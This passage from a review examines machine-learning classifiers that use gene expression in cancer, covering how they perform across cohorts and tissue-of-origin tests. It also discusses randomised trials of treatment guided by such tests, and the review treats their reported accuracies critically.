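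The new frequencies are usually unknown, but an algorithm can estimate them from unlabelled samples by alternately updating the probabilities and the frequencies until both stabilise. After excluding the claudin-low label, Liu and colleagues used this method to raise accuracy from 79.7% to 80.7% on TCGA and from 68.4% to 74.1% on GSE21653. But macro-F1 on TCGA fell from 0.757 to 0.737 because the correction favoured the most common subtype at the expense of rarer ones.

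The algorithm could not detect that the labels did not include claudin-low. Without that information, it estimated that 7.5% of the TCGA tumours were claudin-low, and its accuracy was only 76.0%. Two other detection methods also failed, so researchers have to check which labels a cohort uses.

Domain adaptation trains the model itself to cope with a new source. In one common form, a network learns from labelled training samples and unlabelled new samples together, with the loss

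$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda D$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ measures errors on the labelled samples, $D$ measures how far the hidden-layer values of the two groups differ, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The aim is a hidden layer in which the laboratory no longer matters. This needs a batch of new samples, and it has the same weakness as cohort scaling. If the new source has a different mix of cancers, the network may hide real differences between them in order to make the groups look alike.

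Liang and colleagues use the term more loosely, for models pretrained on a large collection to make them more general. They tested two, IRNet and COMPASS. COMPASS was pretrained on more than 10,000 TCGA profiles and then fine-tuned on patients who had received immunotherapy. Its AUCs on the new cohorts were between 0.31 and 0.55, so pretraining on TCGA did not make it accurate on them. Once trained, such a model can make a prediction from a single patient's profile. Several of the other models normally need retraining on each new cohort, which requires patients there whose response is already known. For one of them, scCURE, feature selection and repeated retraining took more than three days per dataset.

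### Corrections that work for a single patient

A hospital can prevent a classifier from predicting a label without collecting new samples, because it only needs to know which labels the clinic uses. It can also scale a single patient's profile using means and standard deviations stored from earlier patients.

Other methods use only the patient's own profile. One compares each gene with a set of genes whose levels barely differ between the classes. If partial loss of RNA lowers every gene's level by the same amount on a log scale, subtracting the average of this set removes the effect. Another, quantile normalisation, replaces the highest reading in a sample with the highest value in a reference profile, the second highest reading with the second highest value, and so on. It works for one patient if the reference comes from the training data.

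Deng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization and Selecting Non-Differentially Expressed Genes Improve Machine Learning Modelling*, used stable genes to normalise expression data for classifying breast cancer subtypes. They trained models on microarray data and tested them on RNA-seq data, and vice versa. Choosing stable genes for normalisation and variable genes for classification improved performance, and a neural network with quantile normalisation was among the best combinations. Both datasets came from TCGA, however, so the experiment tested generalisation across measurement methods but not across hospitals or patient populations.

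A classifier can also ignore expression levels and use only the order of the genes by expression within a sample. If three genes read 2, 5 and 9, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and these ranks do not change if a laboratory doubles, squares or takes the logarithm of every reading. In *ArrowFlow*, Yilmaz (2026) built a network that works entirely with such rankings and tested it on TCGA data. When Yilmaz distorted the readings without changing their order within each sample, the network's error stayed at 2.5%, while the error of a support vector machine using the raw values rose to 82.6%. Yilmaz points out that any classifier based on ranks has the same protection.

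This protection covers only distortions that affect all genes in the same way. In the earlier two-gene example, an equal loss from both genes left their order intact, but a loss from gene A alone reversed it. Laboratories often distort the measurements of some genes more than others. Yilmaz's experiment did not include such uneven distortions or samples from an outside cohort.

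## Tests on clinical samples and cancers of unknown primary

Patients whose cancer has spread from an unknown site have more to gain from a classifier than the patients in TCGA and ICGC, but their samples are harder to classify. On clinical samples of known origin, published tests identify the cancer correctly in roughly 70% to 95% of cases. If nobody finds the primary tumour, a test's accuracy cannot be measured directly.

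### What changes in the clinic

Research projects usually freeze tissue soon after surgery. Hospitals usually fix it in formalin and embed it in paraffin wax, which preserves how the cells look under a microscope but breaks the RNA into short pieces. Laboratories often measure the damage by the percentage of RNA fragments longer than 200 letters. In *Tumor Genomic and Transcriptomic Analysis Integrated With Liquid Biopsy ctDNA Monitoring*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that this percentage was below 30 in about a third of 31 preserved clinical samples.

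Some samples give no result. Hu, Correa-Medero and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Utility of an H&E-based Tumor Origin Prediction Model*, cite failure rates above 20% for RNA sequencing, which is why they built a model that uses microscope slides instead. *Cancer of unknown primary*, a 2025 review, reports that up to 60% of molecular profiling studies of these cancers failed for lack of adequate tissue. The biopsies are often small, with few tumour cells or large areas of dead tissue.

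A biopsy of a metastasis also contains tissue from the organ the cancer has spread to, and even a little of it can change the expression profile. Suppose the albumin gene is expressed at 10,000 TPM in liver and 1 TPM in breast cancer. If a biopsy of a breast cancer metastasis is 10% liver, albumin will measure about 1,000 TPM. On the $\log_2(\text{TPM}+1)$ scale that is 10, compared with 1 for pure breast cancer and 13.3 for pure liver. The genes typical of breast cancer drop by only about 0.15 on the same scale, so the sample looks like both breast cancer and liver.

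Grewal, Tessier-Cloutier and colleagues (2019), in *Application of a Neural Network Whole Transcriptome–Based Pan-Cancer Method for Diagnosis*, tried to account for this by training their classifier, SCOPE, on 26 kinds of normal tissue as well as 40 tumour types. It mislabelled 41 of 201 clinical samples, and seven of the wrong labels still matched the biopsy site, such as liver cancer for a breast cancer sampled from the liver.

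A patient may have a type of cancer that was missing from the training data. An ordinary classifier will still give that cancer one of the labels it was trained on.

### CUP-AI-Dx on research samples

Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2020) tested a classifier on both research and clinical samples in *CUP-AI-Dx*. They trained a convolutional network on 18,217 tumours of 32 types, 9,274 from TCGA and 8,943 from ICGC, with colon and rectal cancer merged into one type. The network takes the expression of 817 genes in chromosomal order and applies filters of several lengths. They standardised each sample by its own mean and standard deviation, so the method can be applied to a single patient.

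| Test | Samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 18,217 tumours, 32 types | 98.54% |
| TCGA metastases | 394 metastases, 11 types | 96.70% |
| Jackson Laboratory, USA | 23 preserved samples, 6 types | 86.96% |
| University of Melbourne, Australia | 69 preserved samples, 18 types | 72.46% |

The cross-validation figure is probably too high, because Zhao and colleagues chose the genes once, using the whole training set, rather than separately within each fold. But with so many samples, this leak should have had little effect.

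Duplicate tumours are a bigger concern. Divate and colleagues had only 2,085 ICGC tumours left after removing the ones shared with TCGA. Zhao and colleagues used 8,943 and do not mention removing any. Many tumours were therefore probably in their dataset twice, so cross-validation would often have tested the network on tumours it had been trained on. The network scored 97.20% on TCGA data alone.

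The result on metastases is even less informative, because almost all of the 394 samples were melanomas. TCGA collected about 370 metastatic melanomas, which leaves only about 25 samples for the other ten cancer types. The network scored 92.64% when Zhao and colleagues trained it on TCGA alone, but labelling every sample as melanoma would have scored about 93%.

Accuracy on the metastases rose to 96.70% after Zhao and colleagues added the ICGC data to the training set, but the added data may have included the test samples. The combined training set has 537 melanomas, although TCGA has only about 100 primary ones. Most of the others could be ICGC's copies of TCGA's metastatic melanomas. Zhao and colleagues state that they trained on no metastases, but they would need to compare patient identifiers to confirm this.

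### CUP-AI-Dx at two hospitals

The clinical samples do not have this problem, but there were few of them. The network labelled 20 of 23 correctly at the Jackson Laboratory and 50 of 69 in Melbourne. The Wilson interval shows how precisely such small samples measure accuracy. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ samples correct, its 95% limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

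The intervals are 68% to 95% for the Jackson Laboratory samples and 61% to 82% for the Melbourne samples. Both are below the 98.54% accuracy from cross-validation, so the lower accuracy on clinical samples is unlikely to be due to chance.

The difference of 14.5 percentage points between the two hospitals could be due to chance. A similar calculation gives a 95% interval from 7 points in Melbourne's favour to 29 points in the Jackson Laboratory's favour.

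The gap, if real, could have explanations other than better sample preparation at one laboratory. The Jackson Laboratory's samples covered six common cancer types, while Melbourne's covered 18 and included five pancreatic and five bile duct tumours, which the network tended to confuse. Pathologists also struggle to tell these two cancers apart, so some of the reference diagnoses may be wrong. The laboratories also used different preparation kits and sequencing machines, so batch effects may have contributed. A fairer comparison would use only the 26 Melbourne tumours from the Jackson Laboratory's six types, but would still be too small to detect a moderate difference.

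Tran and colleagues later ran CUP-AI-Dx on their own test samples, where it labelled about 71% of metastases correctly, close to the Melbourne result. They had to adjust their data to fit the network's input format, which may have lowered its accuracy.

### Other tests of tissue of origin

SCOPE, Grewal and colleagues' classifier, combines five neural networks and uses 17,688 genes. It scored 97% on held-out TCGA samples. Grewal and colleagues report 86% accuracy on the 201 clinical samples, which came from patients with advanced, previously treated cancers, but their results table lists 160 correct labels, which is 80%. The 86% matches the average precision in the same table.

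Of the 168 biopsies from metastatic sites in this test, 65 were breast cancers. SCOPE labelled 63 of these correctly, but only 68 of the other 103 (66%). It recognised only three of the nine pancreatic cancers.

*GPSai* (Ghani, Helmstetter and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger commercial test. It uses 20 neural networks and combines the expression of about 10,000 genes with the patient's sex and mutations in 227 genes. The researchers trained it on 201,612 tumours that their company, Caris Life Sciences, had profiled for patients. The test returned a prediction for 96.3% of 21,106 other tumours of known type, and 95.0% of those predictions matched the correct one of 26 broad categories.

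GPSai was trained on preserved clinical samples, including metastases, which may be the main reason it did so much better than CUP-AI-Dx. But the same company's laboratory also processed the test samples, so the 95.0% is not evidence of how GPSai would perform on another laboratory's clinical samples. Its only outside test was on TCGA, where it agreed with 97.9% of the labels. Ghani and colleagues compare this with 84.3% for Tempus TO, another commercial RNA test, but the comparison is unfair because Tempus TO distinguishes 68 subtypes.

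Some other tests do not use neural networks. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical validation of a 90-gene expression test for tumor tissue of origin*, evaluated a test that classifies tumours with a linear support vector machine. It measures the expression of 90 genes by PCR, which is cheaper than sequencing. The test correctly classified 1,338 of 1,417 preserved samples (94.4%) from three Chinese hospitals.

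The samples in Sun and colleagues' study were easier to classify than those from most patients with an unknown primary. All came from surgery, contained at least 60% tumour cells and had less than 40% dead tissue. Sun and colleagues excluded needle biopsies and tumours already treated with chemotherapy or radiotherapy. Only 191 of the samples were metastases, and Sun and colleagues do not report accuracy for these separately. Accuracy was 92.1% on samples collected prospectively, mostly tumours with few recognisable features, and 95.7% on archived samples.

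The 94.4% does not show the test's low precision for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The test recognised all 12 mesotheliomas but also gave that label to ten other tumours, so a result of "mesothelioma" was right only 55% of the time.

Tran and colleagues trained OriCUP, a support vector machine that uses RNA-seq measurements of 2,000 genes, on TCGA. In a validation set of 731 samples, it correctly labelled 87.7% of primary tumours and 81.4% of metastases. They also used this set to choose between three gene lists, so the accuracies may be slightly too high. OriCUP reports its two most likely labels for each sample, and Tran and colleagues do not say whether a correct second label counted as a success.

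*OncoTrace‐TOO* (2025) is a logistic regression with a reported overall accuracy of 96.7%, but its clinical validation set had only 14 preserved samples, all with more than 80% tumour cells. Even if a classifier labelled all 14 correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy would run from 78% to 100%.

| Test | Classifier | Clinical samples | Correct | Funding or affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
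| CUP-AI-Dx (Zhao and colleagues) | Convolutional network | 92 | 76% | Public funds, USA and Australia |
| SCOPE (Grewal and colleagues) | Five neural networks | 201 | 80% | Authors at public hospitals and universities |
| GPSai (Ghani and colleagues) | 20 neural networks, RNA and DNA | 21,106 | 95.0% of those answered | Authors all at Caris, which sells the test |
| 90-gene test (Sun and colleagues) | Linear support vector machine | 1,417 | 94.4% | Some authors at Canhelp Genomics, which makes the test |
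| OriCUP (Tran and colleagues) | Support vector machine | 731 | 87.7% of primaries, 81.4% of metastases | Gene Solutions, which employs most of the authors |

The company tests have the highest scores, but they also had easier samples, broader categories or training data from the same laboratory. The table therefore can't show whether commercial interest affected the results. It also can't show whether neural networks are better than simpler classifiers. SCOPE beat a linear classifier on the 201 clinical samples, but Grewal and colleagues, who developed SCOPE, gave the linear classifier a reduced set of genes. OriCUP beat CUP-AI-Dx by about ten percentage points on metastases, but Tran and colleagues, who developed OriCUP, had chosen its genes using those samples.

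Metastases of known origin are only slightly harder to classify than primary tumours. GPSai's accuracy was 96.3% on primary tumours and 93.2% on metastases, and OriCUP's fell by about six points. In *Cancers of unknown primary origin (CUP) are characterized by chromosomal instability (CIN)*, Vikeså, Møller and colleagues (2015) found that a microarray classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 83%. Metastasis is therefore unlikely to be the main reason CUP-AI-Dx scored 98.54% in cross-validation but 72.46% in Melbourne. Duplicate tumours in the cross-validation, preserved tissue and the change of laboratory probably all contributed.

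### When nobody finds the primary tumour

Researchers cannot calculate a classifier's accuracy on cancers of unknown primary because they do not know where each tumour started. They rely on indirect evidence instead.

Most studies use metastases of known origin as a substitute. But a cancer that pathologists cannot place may also be unusual in its gene expression. Vikeså and colleagues tested this with samples from 57 patients whose standard examinations had failed to find a primary. They used a statistical model of each cancer type to calculate how probable a profile $x$ was, and defined an outlier score as

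$$\text{outlier score} = -\log p(x)$$

A high score means the profile is unlike anything in the training data. Among cancers of known type, the error rate was under 10% for scores below 800 and over 25% for scores above 1,000. Most cancers of known type scored below 800, but the median score for cancers of unknown primary was above 1,000. Vikeså and colleagues found no link between these scores and the amount of normal tissue in the samples.

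GPSai returned no result for 16% of 443 cancers of unknown primary, compared with 3.7% of cancers of known type. This is further evidence that accuracy on known metastases probably overstates accuracy on cancers of unknown primary.

Doctors later found the primary tumour for 28 of Vikeså and colleagues' 57 patients, counting five whose diagnosis rested on a consensus among specialists. The classifier's label agreed with the later diagnosis for 18 of the 28 (64%, Wilson interval 46% to 79%). The 18 seem to include two near misses, such as "colon" for a cancer of the small intestine. *Cancer of unknown primary* reports agreement of about 75% across several studies for patients whose primary was found later.

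Patients whose primary is later found may have more typical cancers than the rest. In Vikeså and colleagues' study, these patients had only slightly lower outlier scores on average (991 against 1,031), and the difference could be due to chance. For the other 29 patients, the researchers could only compare the label with the clinical picture, which supported the label in seven cases.

Agreement with doctors' best judgement is the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. *Cancer of Unknown Primary*, a 2021 review, reports agreement of 62.5% to 85% across studies. *90-Gene Expression Profiling for Tissue Origin Diagnosis of Cancer of Unknown Primary* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) reports 95.4%, or 42 of 44 patients. However, the study included only patients diagnosed with one of the test's 21 tumour types, so doctors already had a view about where each cancer came from. High agreement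 in these patients shows that the test can reproduce a diagnosis, but it would be most useful for patients whose doctors can't make one.

The comparison is also circular if the reference diagnosis relies on gene expression. SCOPE's label matched the final diagnosis for 12 of 15 cancers of unknown primary, but doctors had based those diagnoses partly on RNA sequencing of the same tumours. They had also used DNA sequencing, and pathologists had reviewed the results, so the agreement still has some value.

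Evidence is more convincing when the classifier did not use it. For GPSai, pathologists looked for DNA damage typical of sunlight or tobacco, traces of viruses, and fused genes characteristic of particular cancers, such as the fusion of *TMPRSS2* and *ERG* in prostate cancer. When GPSai disagreed with the submitted diagnosis, this evidence supported GPSai more often than the diagnosis. Many tumours have no such marker, so the method can check only some predictions. Survival after test-guided treatment is another indirect measure, but it also depends on how well the treatments work.

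### Accuracy against the share of patients who get an answer

A classifier can make fewer mistakes by giving no answer when its confidence is low. This is called abstention. Suppose a test examines 100 patients and its developers consider several thresholds:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Patients answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 77 | 23 | 77% |
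| 0.5 | 85 | 73 | 12 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 64 | 6 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 48 | 2 | 96% |

These invented figures all describe the same classifier, so the developers could truthfully report an accuracy of 77% or 96%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 avoids ten wrong answers but withholds 25 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be and what doctors would do if the classifier gave no answer.

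Zhao and colleagues had CUP-AI-Dx label every sample, which puts it at a disadvantage in comparisons with tests that abstain. SCOPE was 92% accurate on the 118 of 201 clinical samples for which its confidence was at least 80%. If accuracy here means the share of samples labelled correctly, SCOPE correctly labelled about 109 of those 118 samples but only about 51 (61%) of the other 83.

Ghani and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.55 for GPSai. At this threshold, it classifies about 915 of every 1,000 cancers of known type correctly and 48 incorrectly, and returns no prediction for the other 37. For cancers of unknown primary, the team can report only how often it returns a prediction.

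Patients whose samples fail quality checks also get no result. Sun and colleagues enrolled 1,540 samples for the 90-gene test, but 123 failed these checks, mostly because of degraded RNA. They report 94.4% accuracy for the samples that passed, but the test gave a correct answer for 87% of all enrolled samples.

TransCUPtomics, which Vibert and colleagues published in 2021, uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each profile to a region of a simplified map instead of a single point. This helps to place similar tumours near each other. In *Management and survival of patients with cancer of unknown primary* (2025), a study of patients whose cases went to a French national panel of specialists, TransCUPtomics made predictions with high or moderate confidence for 66 of 91 patients (73%). Some of these predictions contributed to the final diagnosis, but others had no clinical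 use.

Laboratories often require more than a confident prediction before they change a diagnosis. In eight months of routine use, GPSai returned a result for 3,159 of 3,850 cancers of unknown primary, but only 404 patients with these cancers received a new diagnosis. Caris usually changed a diagnosis only if GPSai's score was at least 0.9 and other evidence supported the change.

*Pathologist-initiated whole genome and transcriptome sequencing demonstrates diagnostic utility* (2025) describes similar rules for CUPPA, a predictor that uses DNA and RNA. The hospital's specialists considered its result only if at least 30% of the sample was tumour, and they did not accept a prediction as a diagnosis unless other evidence supported it.

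### Cancers missing from the training data

A confidence threshold does not reliably catch cancers that were missing from the training data. The softmax function, which converts a network's scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between those scores. With three possible cancers, scores of 7, 2 and 2 give the first a probability of 98.7%. Scores of −1, −6 and −6 give the same probability, even though all three may be low because the tumour resembles none of the cancers. The probabilities always add to one, so the network cannot answer "none of these" unless the developers include it as a class.

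SCOPE misclassified three of the 15 cancers of unknown primary: a Ewing sarcoma, a neuroendocrine tumour and a salivary gland cancer. None of these types was in its training data. Its results on mesothelioma would have been more useful to a pathologist. Grewal and colleagues had trained it on only the epithelioid form of mesothelioma, then tested it on 85 mesotheliomas with features of sarcoma, a cancer of connective tissue. For 78 of them, it divided its confidence between mesothelioma and sarcoma. It could do this because both were among its classes.

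An outlier score can help because it measures how unusual a profile is without comparing the labels. Three of Vikeså and colleagues' patients had rare cancers that their classifier had no label for. It labelled two of these cancers as normal tissue and the third as breast cancer. All three had outlier scores above 1,000, so a cut-off at that level would have withheld these three wrong labels, but also at least five correct ones, including those for two kidney cancers and a bladder cancer.

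### Performance by ancestry

None of these studies shows whether the tests work equally well for patients of different ancestry. Most patients in TCGA had European ancestry, so a classifier trained on TCGA could be less accurate for others if gene expression or the mix of tumour subtypes differs between groups.

Sun and colleagues found that the 90-gene test can work well in Chinese hospitals, with an accuracy of 94.4%, but they had no comparison group. Tran and colleagues tested samples from Vietnam and from a published collection of metastases. They do not report results by ancestry, and any difference between the two sets would be hard to attribute to ancestry because the samples also came from different laboratories.

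A useful comparison would test many patients from several groups in one laboratory, matched by cancer type. With only 100 patients in each of two groups and an accuracy of about 85%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would extend about ten percentage points either way. Ghani and colleagues tested 72,421 cancers of known type prospectively, enough to detect much smaller differences if the company also has data on the patients' ancestry.

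## Trials of treatment guided by gene expression tests

Even a test that always identified the primary site correctly would help patients only if their doctors then chose a better treatment. People who evaluate medical tests therefore distinguish three properties. Analytical validity means that the test measures gene expression reliably and gives the same result when repeated. Clinical validity means that its result is correct, for example that a cancer it identifies as pancreatic did start in the pancreas. Clinical utility means that patients do better when their doctors use the test.

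The accuracies reported for tissue-of-origin tests measure clinical validity. Trials of clinical utility should come after analytical and clinical validity are established. This did not happen at Duke University, where trials assigned chemotherapy using predictors built on faulty data.

A test can also change treatment without anyone knowing whether patients benefit. *Breast Cancer Index prompts 4 in 10 physicians to change extended endocrine* (Friedman, 2026) describes an analysis of nearly 3,000 women with early breast cancer. The Breast Cancer Index, a gene expression test, led more than 40% of doctors to change their decision about prolonging hormone therapy, and more of them felt highly confident afterwards. Neither result shows that the new decisions were better. The usual way to find out is a randomised trial comparing patients treated with and without the test.

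### Three trials in cancer of unknown primary

Patients with a cancer of unknown primary usually receive empirical chemotherapy, a combination of drugs that works against many cancers. In three trials, researchers randomly assigned patients to empirical chemotherapy or to site-specific treatment, the standard treatment for the cancer that a gene expression test predicted.

Two of the trials mainly measured progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. They report a hazard ratio, which compares the rate of these events in the two groups at any given time. A ratio of 0.68 means the rate was 32% lower with site-specific treatment, and 1 means no difference.

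| | Hayashi and colleagues | GEFCAPI 04 | Fudan CUP-001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Microarray | CancerTYPE ID or Pathwork Tissue of Origin | 90-gene test |
| Patients analysed | 101 | 243 | 182 |
| Empirical drugs | Carboplatin and paclitaxel | Cisplatin and gemcitabine | Platinum with a taxane or gemcitabine |
| Main endpoint | Survival at one year | Progression-free survival | Progression-free survival |
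| Result, site-specific against empirical | 44.0% against 54.9% | Hazard ratio 0.95 (0.72 to 1.25) | Hazard ratio 0.68 (0.49 to 0.93) |
| Overall survival | Median 9.8 against 12.5 months | Hazard ratio 0.92 (0.69 to 1.23) | Hazard ratio 0.74 (0.52 to 1.06) |

*Randomized Phase II Trial Comparing Site-Specific Treatment Based on Gene Expression Profiling* (Hayashi, Kurata and colleagues, 2019), a Japanese study, was the first of these trials to appear in a journal. One-year survival was 10.9 percentage points lower with site-specific treatment. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the two survival percentages, runs from 30 points lower to 8 points higher, so the trial was too small to rule out either serious harm or a moderate benefit. According to 2 Minute Medicine, 130 patients were randomised, which means 29 are missing from the analysis. Losing that many can make the groups less comparable.

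The test's predictions look doubtful. According to The ASCO Post's *Standard Site-Specific Therapy Based on Gene-Expression Profiling vs Empirical Chemotherapy*, it most often predicted pancreatic cancer (21%), stomach cancer (21%) and lymphoma (20%). Pathologists can usually tell lymphoma from other cancers by staining the tissue, so it is odd that the test predicted lymphoma for so many cancers whose origin they could not identify. Some of these biopsies may have come from lymph nodes, whose normal cells resemble lymphoma in their gene expression.

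GEFCAPI 04, a larger international trial, excluded patients with types of unknown primary cancer that have a better prognosis. ESMO's *Treatment tailored by molecular gene expression analysis fails to improve outcome* (2019) reports almost no difference in progression-free survival. The 60 patients with suspected cancers that respond poorly to cisplatin and gemcitabine also did no better with site-specific treatment, although the investigators had expected it to help this group most.

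Fudan CUP-001, conducted at a single hospital in Shanghai, used the 90-gene test that Sun and colleagues had found to be 94.4% accurate on surgical samples. The investigators' *Abstract 402O* describes the participants as newly diagnosed patients whose cancer could not be treated locally with the aim of a cure. The ASCO Post's *Previously Untreated Cancer of Unknown Primary* reports median progression-free survival of 9.6 months with site-specific treatment and 6.6 months with empirical chemotherapy. Median overall survival was 28.2 and 19.0 months respectively, but the confidence interval for the hazard ratio includes 1, so the trial did not establish that site-specific treatment extended survival. Serious side effects of treatment were uncommon, at 6% with site-specific treatment and 2% with empirical chemotherapy.

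### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may be due to chance. Dividing Fudan's hazard ratio for progression-free survival by GEFCAPI's gives 0.72 (95% interval 0.47 to 1.09), so the two trials are statistically compatible. An average weighted towards the more precise trial gives a hazard ratio of 0.82 (0.67 to 1.02) for progression-free survival and 0.84 (0.67 to 1.06) for overall survival. This is a rough summary of two rather different trials, but it suggests a modest benefit or none.

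Differences in how often the tests gave a prediction are unlikely to explain much of the difference between the trials' results. In Fudan CUP-001, the 90-gene test made no prediction for 26% of the site-specific group, who then received empirical chemotherapy. In GEFCAPI 04, 26% of the corresponding group also did not receive tailored treatment. In the Japanese trial, every patient had a prediction. A test that always gives a prediction will probably make more mistakes on unusual tumours, and a patient with a wrong prediction may receive drugs that do not suit the cancer instead of a broadly active combination.

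The 90-gene test may have been more accurate than the others, but none of the trials could measure this. The available treatments probably mattered more. In GEFCAPI 04, the most common prediction was cancer of the pancreas or bile ducts, at 19%. These cancers respond poorly to most drugs, and the standard treatment for bile duct cancer was cisplatin and gemcitabine, which the control group also received, so a correct prediction of bile duct cancer would not have changed the treatment. In Fudan CUP-001, the leading predictions were cancers of the stomach or oesophagus (15%), lung (13%), ovary (12%), cervix (12%) and breast (10%), several of which respond better to treatment. The trial also enrolled patients until 2021, and by then immunotherapy had become standard for some of these cancers. However, a platinum drug with a taxane is also the usual chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, so the two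 groups' treatments overlapped in this trial too.

A short calculation shows how quickly such overlaps shrink the measured effect. Let $c$ be the share of patients who get a prediction, $a$ the share of predictions that are right, and $t$ the share of correctly identified cancers for which a better treatment exists than empirical chemotherapy. If the better treatment multiplies the hazard by $\theta$, and a wrong prediction does no harm, the hazard ratio for the whole trial starts at

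$$\text{HR} = 1 - c\,a\,t\,(1-\theta)$$

Suppose 74% of patients get a prediction, 75% of the predictions are right, 40% of those cancers have a better treatment, and that treatment halves the hazard. Only 22% of the patients benefit, and the hazard ratio is 0.89. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given hazard ratio at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly

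$$\text{events} = \frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln \text{HR})^2}$$

where an event is a progression or death. That is about 2,300 events for a ratio of 0.89. The GEFCAPI investigators planned to detect a ratio of 0.625, which needs only about 140. Their trial could therefore have missed a treatment strategy that greatly helped one patient in five.

The true benefit in the Shanghai trial is probably smaller than the reported hazard ratio of 0.68 implies. By the same formula, if 26% of the site-specific group received empirical chemotherapy anyway, that ratio requires an average fall in hazard of 43% among the rest, including patients whose predictions were wrong and those whose drugs were much the same as in the control group. At the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.93, the required fall is only 9%.

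The patients also differed between trials. Median survival with empirical chemotherapy was 19.0 months in Fudan CUP-001 and 12.5 months in the Japanese trial, while median survival in GEFCAPI 04 was between 10 and 11 months. Patients whose cancers respond to drugs have more to gain from the right choice of drug, and small trials can have more of these patients in one group by chance. In the Japanese trial, the 30 patients predicted to have more treatable cancers had a median progression-free survival of 5.5 months, compared with 3.9 months for the other 71, according to The ASCO Post. *Gene expression profiling identifies responsive patients with cancer of unknown primary* describes a similar use of predicted origin in a trial of carboplatin, paclitaxel and everolimus. A predicted origin can thus help indicate a patient's prognosis even if it does not lead to better treatment.

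Deciding when a cancer has progressed involves judgement. In GEFCAPI 04, the hazard ratio was 0.95 when central reviewers assessed progression but 0.80 (0.60 to 1.06) when local doctors did. It is hard to keep doctors unaware of the treatment when one group receives many different regimens, and knowing it may influence how they read a scan. Overall survival does not depend on this judgement, and neither trial showed a clear improvement in it.

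A more efficient trial would test every patient first and randomise only those whose predicted cancer has a clearly better treatment. In the example above, only wrong predictions would then dilute the treatment effect. The expected hazard ratio becomes 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, so about 140 events would be enough. The result would apply only to those patients, but they are the ones whose treatment the test could change.

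### Prosigna and the OPTIMA trial

The evidence for gene expression tests is stronger in breast cancer, where doctors use them to decide which patients can safely go without chemotherapy. Prosigna measures the expression of the 50 genes that define the PAM50 subtypes and uses the same formula for every patient to calculate a score for the risk that the cancer will return.

UBC News' *Genomic test co-invented by UBC researchers can help millions of breast cancer* describes the results of OPTIMA, an international trial of Prosigna reported in 2026. The trial enrolled 4,429 patients aged 40 or over with hormone-sensitive breast cancer. More than 90% had cancer in their lymph nodes, for which doctors normally recommend chemotherapy.

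After surgery, one group received chemotherapy followed by hormone therapy, whatever their score. In the other group, patients with a high score received the same treatment, while those with a low score received hormone therapy alone. The trial could therefore directly compare low-scoring patients with and without chemotherapy. Low-scoring patients made up 68% of participants, or about 3,000 people. After five years, 95% of those who had received chemotherapy were alive without a recurrence, compared with 94% of those who had not.

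With about 1,500 low-scoring patients in each group, the 95% interval for this one-point difference runs from roughly 0.6 points in favour of omitting chemotherapy to 2.6 points in favour of giving it. UBC News, published by the university where one of the test's inventors works, says that chemotherapy has "no net benefit" for these patients. The figures are also compatible with a small benefit, which some patients might want but many would decline because of the side effects. Recurrences after five years are common in this kind of breast cancer and could still change the comparison.

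OPTIMA provides direct evidence of clinical utility because the test determined the treatment and the researchers then followed the patients. This evidence came long after the research behind Prosigna began in the early 2000s, and well after the test gained regulatory approval in Canada, the United States and Europe.

This evidence does not automatically apply to a neural network that predicts PAM50 subtypes from RNA-seq data. OPTIMA used Prosigna's risk score to choose treatment, so agreement on subtype is not enough. The network would have to reproduce the score and place patients on the same side of OPTIMA's cut-off, when tested on samples from the laboratory where doctors planned to use the model.

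None of the tests in these four trials uses deep learning. The 90-gene test is a linear support vector machine, and Prosigna compares a tumour's gene expression with average subtype profiles and calculates a weighted score. The two GEFCAPI tests and the Japanese microarray algorithm were developed before deep networks became common in this field.

### A deep learning test built from the TAILORx trial

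A newer breast cancer test uses deep learning, and its developers built it with samples from the randomised trial TAILORx. The trial enrolled 10,273 women with early hormone-sensitive breast cancer that had not reached the lymph nodes. Doctors measured each tumour's 21-gene recurrence score, sold as Oncotype DX. The trial randomly assigned women with scores of 11 to 25 to hormone therapy with or without chemotherapy. *Breast Cancer*, a review of subtype-specific treatments, reports that hormone therapy alone was not inferior to the combination in this range, though some women aged 50 or younger benefited from chemotherapy.

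Sparano, Lama and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models Integrating Image, Clinical, and Molecular Data*, used stored tissue from TAILORx to predict whether a cancer would return elsewhere in the body. Their model, ICM+, combines three sources of data:

- microscope slides of the tumour
- the patient's age and menopausal status, and the tumour's size and grade
- the expression of 42 genes, including all the genes from Oncotype DX, the Breast Cancer Index and a third test, EndoPredict

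The model cuts each slide into small tiles. A network pretrained on other pathology images converts each tile into 768 numbers, and a transformer condenses all the tiles into 256 numbers for the whole slide. A multilayer perceptron then calculates a risk score from these 256 numbers and the clinical and gene data. The deep learning is therefore used mostly to read the slide, and most of the genes on the list come from older tests.

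Sparano and colleagues measured performance with the C-index. For pairs of patients in which it is known whose cancer returned first, this is the share in which that patient had the higher risk score. Guessing gives 0.5. AACR's *A Multimodal AI Model May Improve Recurrence Risk Stratification* (2025) gives the results:

| Patients and outcome | ICM+ | Oncotype DX |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, any distant recurrence within 15 years | 0.705 | 0.617 |
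| Cross-validation, recurrence after five years | 0.656 | 0.518 |
| Held-out patients, any distant recurrence | 0.733 | 0.631 |
| Held-out patients, recurrence after five years | 0.705 | 0.527 |

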